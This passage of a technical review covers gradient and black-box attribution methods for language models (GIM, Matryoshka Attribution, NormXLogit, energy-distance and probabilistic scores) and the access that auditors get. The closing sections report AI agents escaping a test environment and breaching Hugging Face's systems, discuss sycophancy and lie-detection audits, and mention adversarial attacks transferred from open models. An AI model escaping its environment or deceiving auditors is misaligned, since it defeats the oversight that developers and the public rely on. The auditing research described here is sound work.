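The second score has a gradient of zero for the same reason. Lowering only one of the two scores, even by a lot, shifts its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Lowering both scores shifts the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

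The gradient is zero only because the gain at one position cancels the loss at the other. The softmax is not saturated in the usual sense, since it responds most strongly to a change in one score when the weight is 0.5. Computing the softmax exactly, as AtP* does, does not correct this, because the actual effect of patching a single score is also zero.

To see how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues searched language models for influential attention patterns in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together changed the output by more than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. This is expected because they selected patterns for which the formula predicts that gap. The number of cases is better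 evidence of how common self-repair is, although it depends on the chosen thresholds.

### Three corrections to the backward pass

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) keeps the formula for edge attribution patching but makes three changes to the backward pass. The forward pass is unchanged, so the model's output is too. GIM needs about as much computation as plain gradients.

The first correction addresses self-repair by computing the softmax gradient at a higher temperature. Edin and colleagues divide the attention scores by 2 and recompute the weights, which makes them more even and gives more weight to positions that had little attention. For example, if the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the values are again 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary gradient of the first score is 0.495 · 0.01, or about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the gradient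 rises to 0.015. The higher temperature is meant to approximate the effect of changing several scores together. They chose the method by experiment and picked the temperature using one model on two of their test datasets.

The second correction, already proposed for attribution patching, holds the denominator in layer normalisation fixed. Edin and colleagues use it because removing a component usually shortens the hidden vector, and normalisation then amplifies what remains, which partly hides the effect of the removal.

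The third halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues call it "Gradient Norm", although it doesn't involve the length of a gradient. In their example, an input X = 3 produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to zero reduces the product by 180. The derivative of the product is 4 · 15 + 5 · 12 = 120, so the first-order estimate is 3 · 120 = 360, twice the true change. Halving the gradient to 60 gives the correct estimate, 3 · 60 = 180.

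Halving is wrong when a component affects only one of the two factors. If the key stayed at 15, the ordinary estimate of 3 · 4 · 15 = 180 would be exact, and halving would reduce it to 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for components that contribute unequally to the query and the key.

### GIM's results

GIM beat the input path in all 11 combinations, with an average CPR of 2.13 compared with 1.56. Edin and colleagues say the gains are especially large on multi-step reasoning tasks, such as arithmetic and science questions. The science results support this, but on arithmetic the score rose only from 0.99 to 1.09. The largest gain was on the colour questions with Qwen-2.5, where the prompt contains the answer.

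Other approaches that combine information from several sources also improve on the input path. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both did particularly well in a competition on this benchmark. One combination of methods scored 2.23 for GPT-2 Small on names and 1.22 for Qwen-2.5 on colours, compared with 2.24 and 2.47 for GIM.

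On CMD, GIM only matched the input path, at 0.07. Edin and colleagues attribute GIM's higher CPR to separating positive and negative effects better. They consider CMD flawed because a method that correctly finds a harmful component gives it a large absolute score, so the component enters the circuit and lowers faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues intended CMD to include such components, since a complete account of how a model performs a task includes the parts that work against the right answer.

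The same backward pass can also score input tokens. Edin and colleagues multiplied the corrected gradient at each token embedding by the difference between that embedding and the embedding of a space. They tested this on seven instruction-tuned models and six datasets, using two measures. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the output when the highest-ranked tokens are replaced first (higher is better), and sufficiency is the average fall when the lowest-ranked tokens are replaced first (lower is better). For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for gradient times input, 0.20 for integrated gradients and 0.69 for GIM.

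The closest competitor, AttnLRP, scored 0.66. Like GIM, it fixes the normalisation and halves products, but it leaves the softmax gradient unchanged. It beat GIM in several other tests, including hate-speech detection with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, where it scored 0.85 and GIM 0.80. These results suggest that the temperature adjustment does not account for most of GIM's advantage.

The ablations suggest the same. Edin and colleagues removed each correction from GIM, and also added each one alone to the plain gradient. The table gives comprehensiveness averaged over five models and six datasets. Full GIM averaged 0.67 and the plain gradient 0.38.

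| Correction | GIM without it | Plain gradient with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Higher softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Fixed normalisation | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Halved products | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Removing the temperature adjustment made almost no difference, although it is meant to correct for self-repair, the paper's main explanation for why gradients fail. The effect was slightly larger on sufficiency, which worsened from 0.29 to 0.32. Halving products mattered most, and fixing the normalisation helped only when combined with it. The tests used tokens, which take less computation, and Edin and colleagues assume the findings carry over to circuits. The temperature adjustment might matter more in circuits, because many edges lead directly into the queries and keys of attention heads.

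Arora and colleagues also tuned and retested several methods on the benchmark's validation set and found no advantage for GIM in ranking whole nodes instead of edges. GIM had an average CPR of 1.31, compared with 1.32 for AttnLRP and 1.30 for the input path with ten steps. The input path scored 0.82 with five steps, so its apparent weakness on nodes came largely from using too few steps. For edges, going from five steps to ten raised its average only from 1.56 to 1.61.

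They also compared these node rankings with those from their own, more accurate method. The weaker gradient methods clearly ranked MLP blocks differently from that method, but not attention heads. This is a reason to look for errors outside attention too, although self-repair could still be a cause, because a gradient that vanishes inside attention also distorts the scores of earlier MLP blocks.

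### Individual and joint effects

Edin and colleagues use a story from the philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl to illustrate the reason for estimating joint effects. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him, so if we test one soldier at a time, neither appears to have made a difference.

Edin and colleagues doubt that the joint effect is always the right one to measure. It is correct when an intervention changes several interacting attention scores, but if only one score changes, the individual effect is correct, and it may really be zero. An intervention in an early layer can influence later attention scores by so many routes that it is difficult to work out which scores will change. GIM assumes that all the interacting scores change, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive.

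Their measurements by layer may reflect this difficulty. In tests on three models, GIM did better than the other gradient methods in the early layers, while the input path did slightly better in the middle and late layers. A change in an early layer passes through many attention steps, so it is more likely to alter several scores together. Edin and colleagues' explanation is instead that language models mainly use their attention heads in the early layers, so most of GIM's corrections take effect there.

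### Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues, avoids choosing between individual and joint effects by learning a ranking from circuits of many sizes. Every component starts with a score of zero. In each training step, the method

- draws a circuit size k at random, along with a pair of prompts;
- gives each component i a mask mᵢ = sigmoid(scoreᵢ + c), with c chosen so that the masks add up to k;
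- sets the component's activation to mᵢ times the value it computes in this run plus (1 − mᵢ) times its counterfactual value;
- adjusts the scores by gradient descent to increase the logit difference in favour of the original answer.

The model's own weights stay fixed. A component with a high score keeps most of its activation even when k is small, so the learned order gives a set of nested circuits.

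Arora and colleagues report that it ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses the private test set. Its average CPR for edges was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it led in every combination of model and task, by 46 to 343 per cent. GIM's 2.13 comes from the public test set, so it is not directly comparable.

A CPR of 5.6 implies that faithfulness, weighted as in the benchmark, averaged about 7 across the circuits smaller than the whole model. These circuits therefore favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. The method trains on the same logit difference that CPR measures, so the score shows that it is very good at finding edges whose removal increases that difference. The score is weaker evidence that the remaining edges reproduce the model's normal behaviour.

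Arora and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, compactness. At each circuit size, they calculate the share of cases in which the circuit gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one. They then average these shares on a logarithmic scale of size, so that an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the components counts as much as one from 10 to 20 per cent. Compactness can't exceed 1, and it gives small circuits much more weight. Matryoshka Attribution was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component, so its lead is much smaller than on CPR.

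### One training step as a gradient score

Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step recovers a form of integrated gradients. Suppose that there are N components, all with a score of zero. Their masks are then equal, at t = k/N, so every component is mixed with its counterfactual value in the same proportion. Let dᵢ(t) be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to component i's activation, multiplied by the difference between its own value and its counterfactual value in this mixed run. The derivative of the logit difference with respect to the component's score is

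t(1 − t) · [dᵢ(t) − d̄(t)]

The factor t(1 − t) is the slope of the sigmoid. The average over all components, d̄(t), appears because the masks must add up to k, so raising one mask lowers the others. Averaging over all circuit sizes gives an expected first update proportional to

∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) · [dᵢ(t) − d̄(t)] dt

up to an error that shrinks as the number of components grows. Subtracting the same average from every component does not affect the ranking. The first update therefore ranks components by gradients averaged along a path from the counterfactual run to the original, with the most weight on the middle. The plain gradient is the value at t = 1, which has no weight at all.

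Like the input path, this path changes every layer together, but it mixes the components' activations instead of the token embeddings. Choosing small circuits more often during training shifts the weight towards the counterfactual run. In the experiments, this improved compactness but lowered CPR somewhat.

The proof applies to ordinary gradient descent, but the main results use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update. In the limit of Adam's usual setting, the first step depends only on the signs of the differences. The two optimisers still gave similar results for nodes, with average CPRs on the validation set of 2.06 for Adam and 2.00 for ordinary gradient descent.

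In an ablation, Arora and colleagues accumulated the gradients without letting the scores change the masks, and the average CPR for nodes was 1.33, almost the same as for integrated gradients. It rose to 2.06 when the scores could change the masks, and to 2.30 when they also used ten times as many steps. Once the scores begin to differ, each gradient comes from a run that keeps the components ranked highest so far and replaces most of the rest, so a component's score depends on which others remain in the circuit.

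## Closed models and embedding services: what can be computed without full access

The benchmark's gradient methods require access to a model's weights. Many people use closed services that take text and return a vector or a written reply. Some of these users can still compute one of the two gradient norms exactly, while others can only change the input and see how the output changes.

### A classifier built on an embedding service

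Suppose a company sends each customer message to an embedding service, which returns one vector h per message. The company then trains its own classifier on these vectors to flag complaints. The service is the encoder and the classifier is the head, so the company can compute the hidden gradient but not the input gradient. The simplest head is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The gradient of the logit with respect to h is w for every message. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)w, so its norm depends only on the classifier's confidence, which the company can already see from p. The norm is 0.25‖w‖ at p = 0.5 and 0.0099‖w‖ at p = 0.99, which is about 25 times smaller. The norm can't show which words mattered, because the whole message has only one vector.

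Some services scale every vector to length 1. A change in the message can then change the direction of h but not its length, so only the part of w perpendicular to h contributes to the first-order change in the logit. That part has length √(‖w‖² − (w·h)²), which varies between messages. But w·h is the logit minus b, so this corrected norm is again a function of the classifier's output.

With a nonlinear head, the gradient can differ between messages that have the same output. An example is the head f = 4·ReLU(h₁ − 0.48) + 3h₂, which outputs 2.88 at both h = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (0.28, 0.96). At the first point, the gradient is (4, 3) and its norm is 5. At the second, the ReLU term is zero, so the gradient is (0, 3) and its norm is 3. The company could use these norms to find messages whose scores are sensitive to small changes in h, but it would still have only one number per message.

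To reach the words, the company can delete word i, embed the shortened message and get a new vector h₋ᵢ. With the logistic head, the deletion lowers the logit by exactly

w·(h − h₋ᵢ)

A message of n words takes n + 1 calls to the service. In the following example, w = (3, 4).

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| h − h₋ᵢ | (0.4, −0.3) | (0.06, 0.08) |
| Distance the vector moves | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fall in the logit | 0 | 0.5 |

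Word A moves the embedding five times as far as word B, but in a direction that the classifier ignores, so distance alone would rank the words wrongly. The hidden gradient w corrects this because it gives the direction that changes the classifier's output. For a nonlinear head, the company can run the head on h₋ᵢ and compare the outputs. It can also reuse the same vectors for any other classifier trained on the service's embeddings.

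These are leave-one-out scores, so they can miss redundant words. Testing every pair in a 50-word message would take another 1,225 calls.

### Hidden states without a backward pass

Other systems let users read a model's hidden states but not run a backward pass. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, score tokens with a single forward pass by multiplying two quantities:

score of token i = ‖xᵢ‖ · z(hᵢ)

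Here xᵢ is the token's embedding and hᵢ is the final layer's vector at that token's position. The classifier head normally receives the vector of the classification token or, in left-to-right models, of the last token. z(hᵢ) is the logit of the predicted class when the head receives hᵢ instead. To compute z(hᵢ), the user needs the head as well as the hidden states.

The first factor relies on earlier research that found longer embeddings for rarer, more informative tokens. The second assumes that each final vector still represents its own token. The measurements on BERT give mixed support for this assumption. A token could usually be identified from its final vector, but its median contribution to that vector was only about 11 per cent.

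A high NormXLogit score for a token means that the classification head would favour the predicted class if it received that token's final vector. The score does not measure sensitivity, because the head reads the final vector at only one position, so the gradients with respect to the other final vectors are zero. In a left-to-right model, an early token's vector also contains nothing about later words, so the vector for "great" in "great cast, terrible film" is the same whatever follows it.

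The product of embedding norm and logit also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero for the logits. Suppose two tokens have embedding norms of 1 and 2 and logits of 3 and 1, so their scores are 3 and 2. Adding 2 to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but the scores become 5 and 6 and the ranking reverses. Subtracting the mean logit over all classes would prevent this.

Abbasi and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 10 to 90 per cent of tokens and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. A larger fall indicates a better ranking. They masked tokens in BERT and deleted them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives results for film-review sentences (SST-2) and for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

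| Score | SST-2, Llama 2 | SST-2, BERT | MNLI, Llama 2 | MNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.421 | 0.361 |
| Gradient norm | 0.216 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.460 |
| Gradient times input | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.448 | 0.466 |
| Embedding norm alone | 0.299 | 0.311 | 0.420 | 0.393 |
| Logit alone | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
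| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.556 |

NormXLogit beat all three gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three classification tasks. On SST-2 with Llama 2, every gradient method did worse than a random ranking. Abbasi and colleagues reduced each gradient method to an L1 norm, which has no sign, while their own score includes a signed logit. In the earlier masking tests on SST-2, signed integrated gradients did far better than unsigned gradient norms, so the comparison may understate what gradients can do.

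The embedding norm alone also beat the gradient methods on SST-2 with Llama 2, although it does not depend on the prediction. Deleting rare words apparently does a lot of damage whether or not the model relied on them. Multiplying by the norm improved on the logit alone in six of the nine combinations, tied in one and did worse in two, so most of the method's success comes from the logit.

The result changed when Abbasi and colleagues kept only the top-ranked tokens. At least one gradient method then preserved the prediction better than NormXLogit in eight of the nine combinations. On MNLI, NormXLogit did worse than a random ranking with both Llama 2 and BERT. The researchers suggest that NormXLogit finds tokens that matter in context but can't support the prediction without that context.

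On BERT, DecompX, which splits the vectors inside each layer, did better than NormXLogit on all three classification tasks, with a fall of 0.574 on SST-2, but it requires the model's weights. NormXLogit's clearest advantage is its speed. It took 0.36 seconds to process a text of 512 tokens, compared with 0.78 for the gradient norm. With the largest batches that fitted in 48 gigabytes of memory, NormXLogit took 0.0005 seconds per text and the gradient norm took 0.0076.

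If an interface also lets users overwrite hidden states, they can run activation patching, which needs only forward passes. They can even estimate a gradient norm. Suppose u is a random vector whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Moving the activation slightly along u changes the output at a rate of g·u, where g is the gradient, and

average of (g·u)² = ‖g‖²

Estimating the norm of a gradient takes far fewer runs than estimating the gradient itself. With 50 random directions, the typical error in the norm is about 10 per cent. Estimating the whole gradient one entry at a time would take 4,096 runs for a vector with 4,096 entries.

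### Text-only models

A chat service that returns only text has no visible logit to compare. Its replies also vary by chance, so a different reply after a changed word proves little. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare whole batches of replies. Their method has four steps:

- GPT-4 suggests about three near-synonyms for each word in the prompt.
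- The chat model answers the original prompt 40 times, and answers each version with one word replaced another 40 times.
- An embedding model turns every reply into a vector, so that replies with the same meaning but different wording lie close together.
- For each replacement, the energy distance measures how far the new batch lies from the original one.

The energy distance is twice the mean distance between replies from different batches, minus the mean distance within each batch. A word's score is the average energy distance over its synonyms. A 50-word prompt with three synonyms per word requires 6,040 replies, whereas one backward pass through an open model gives a gradient for every token.

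Even two batches of replies to the same prompt have a positive energy distance, because their averages differ by chance. To allow for this, Rauba and colleagues pool the two batches, shuffle them 500 times and recompute the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original distance.

The method then averages the p-values over a word's synonyms, which can hide an effect. If three synonyms give 0.001, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.27, though one replacement clearly changed the replies. In the paper's clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and the paper concludes from this that the model is stable. But the test may have been too weak to detect an effect, because it used 40 replies per version and averaged the p-values.

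The energy distance can also miss real changes. Rauba and colleagues chose it partly because it should detect more than a shift in the average, but they combine it with cosine distance. The formula then reduces to the squared distance between the two batches' average vectors, after each reply's vector is scaled to length 1. For example, a batch with replies at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) has the same average as one with replies at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), so the score is zero even though the batches have no replies in common. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance, the score would be above zero.

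Like an input gradient norm, the score is unsigned and based on small changes. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in the replies divided by the size of the change in the word, but their algorithm leaves out the division. A word can therefore rank higher just because its synonyms are further from it in meaning.

Their evidence consists of examples and checks on the method's settings. They don't test the method on a task where the important words are known beforehand. In one example, a model's legal advice depended on a person's name, which should have been irrelevant. An auditor could treat this as a useful warning and follow it up. In another, the method highlighted "agreement" and "California" in a contract. They take this as a sign that the model attends to the right terms, but a plausible ranking may still be unfaithful to how the model produced its output.

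### Scores from next-token probabilities

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid sampling by keeping one reply fixed and calculating its probability. If r is the reply, the score of a prompt token is

A = log [P(r | the full prompt) / P(r | the prompt with that token unknown)]

To calculate the denominator, they put every token v in the vocabulary at that position and average the reply's probability, weighting each v by how likely it is given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so they obtain these weights with Bayes' rule:

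weight of v ∝ P(v | the text before it) · P(the rest of the prompt | the text before it, v)

Suppose a reply has a probability of 0.8 with the original token and 0.2 with its only alternative. If the two tokens are equally likely in that position, the denominator is 0.5 and the score is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the original has a weight of 0.95, the denominator is 0.77 and the score is only 0.04. In general, the score can't exceed minus the logarithm of the original token's weight. A low score can therefore mean that the rest of the prompt implied the token, even if replacing it would change the reply.

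This method does not work with a text-only chat service because it needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues say these are easy to get when a model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Anyone running a model locally can usually compute gradients too, so the method's real advantages are that it measures the effect of actual token replacements and has no baseline or other settings to choose.

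Fixing the reply removes sampling noise, leaving only small rounding differences between runs on graphics processors. But the calculation needs nearly four million forward passes for a 30-token prompt if the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most likely tokens but have not yet tested this.

The evaluation covered eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. In most cases, the paper's score did better than or about as well as five alternatives on tests such as deleting the top-ranked tokens. The alternatives included gradient times input and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered prompts. Seven prompts are too few to rank the methods reliably.

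The sign of a score can help improve a prompt. Llama-3.2-1B gave a confused answer to a prompt that began with the word "Passage" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, meaning that other tokens in its place made the reply more likely. The model's probabilities favoured the ending of "Sentence", and when Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model answered clearly.

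### Gradients from a substitute model

A user without access to a closed model's gradients might compute them on an open model and assume that the resulting importance ranking also holds for the closed model. Research on adversarial attacks offers limited support for this assumption. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from optimising inputs with an open model's gradients, so the models must share some weaknesses. But an attacker needs only one input that works and can discard the failures, while an importance ranking has to be right about most of the words in a particular text.

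Rauba and colleagues offer the closest available evidence on rankings, although they compared replacement scores rather than gradients. The rank correlations between GPT-4's word scores and those of five open models ranged from −0.07 to 0.04. For GPT-3.5 they ranged from −0.07 to 0.38, and the correlation between the two GPT models was only 0.14. On these figures, a user could have learned almost nothing about GPT-4's ranking from an open model's.

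Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise. The comparison does not include two runs of the same model, which would show how high the correlation could be. The models are also several generations old. Until someone tests newer models, and gradients in particular, a substitute's gradients are best used to choose which words to test. Users can remove the substitute's top-ranked words from prompts to the closed model and check whether the replies change more than when they remove random words.

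### How much access auditors need

These limits are more serious for auditors, who may have to establish why a system made a harmful decision. Casper and colleagues argue that explanations based only on queries are often misleading. Such explanations can fail to identify which inputs caused a decision, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers without fixing the underlying problem. A language model's own explanation of its answer also tends not to match how it reached the answer.

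Their example of what internal access adds is a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect answers that do not look sycophantic, while one with access to activations could check whether a classifier can use them to predict if the user is liberal or conservative. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

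The opposing argument is that query tests measure the system's behavior, which is what affects people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the results of these tests are certain to match how the system behaves in practice, and that the tests work for any architecture. Gradient scores are not guaranteed to match that behavior, and with Llama 2 they did worse than random. An auditor with full access would still have to check them by changing the input.

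Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of access directly. They trained small networks to carry out three audits with different amounts of access, data and compute:

- To estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest auditing networks. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
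- To detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input, predictions alone were useless. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random manipulated response above a random honest one, was about 0.50. Adding the logit raised it by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05.
- To detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

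In the lie-detection audit, more data did not fully make up for limited access. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. But detectors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind of lie, more access made the detectors worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned features specific to the training lies.

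These results support giving auditors some internal access for some tasks. They do not show what gradients would add, because the highest level of access in the study was hidden activations.

### Security objections and current practice

Developers worry that internal access could expose their models. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct a model's embedding layer or even its weights. Log-probabilities alone can reveal the size of its hidden vectors. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry knowledge from one company to another.

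The logistic head shows how gradients can expose a model's weights. The gradient of its logit is w, so a single gradient reveals every weight except the bias b, which can then be computed from one logit. The gradient's norm reveals only the length of w. A developer could therefore compute gradient norms on its own servers and return one number per token. This would expose much less than returning the full vectors, although many norms together might still leak information.

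The de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues propose would also keep the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors could develop tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or they could work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. The technical work is unfinished, because an interface flexible enough for serious research is harder to secure.

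Outside evaluators mostly have query access, and sometimes also see the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations and requires "appropriate" access without defining that term. Charnock and colleagues would reserve gradients for their highest access level, intended for cases such as a large jump in capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers still decide how much access to give, but cites tests by the US and UK government institutes as examples of deeper access.

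Access can remain limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

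In September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes an open letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for this arrangement. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.
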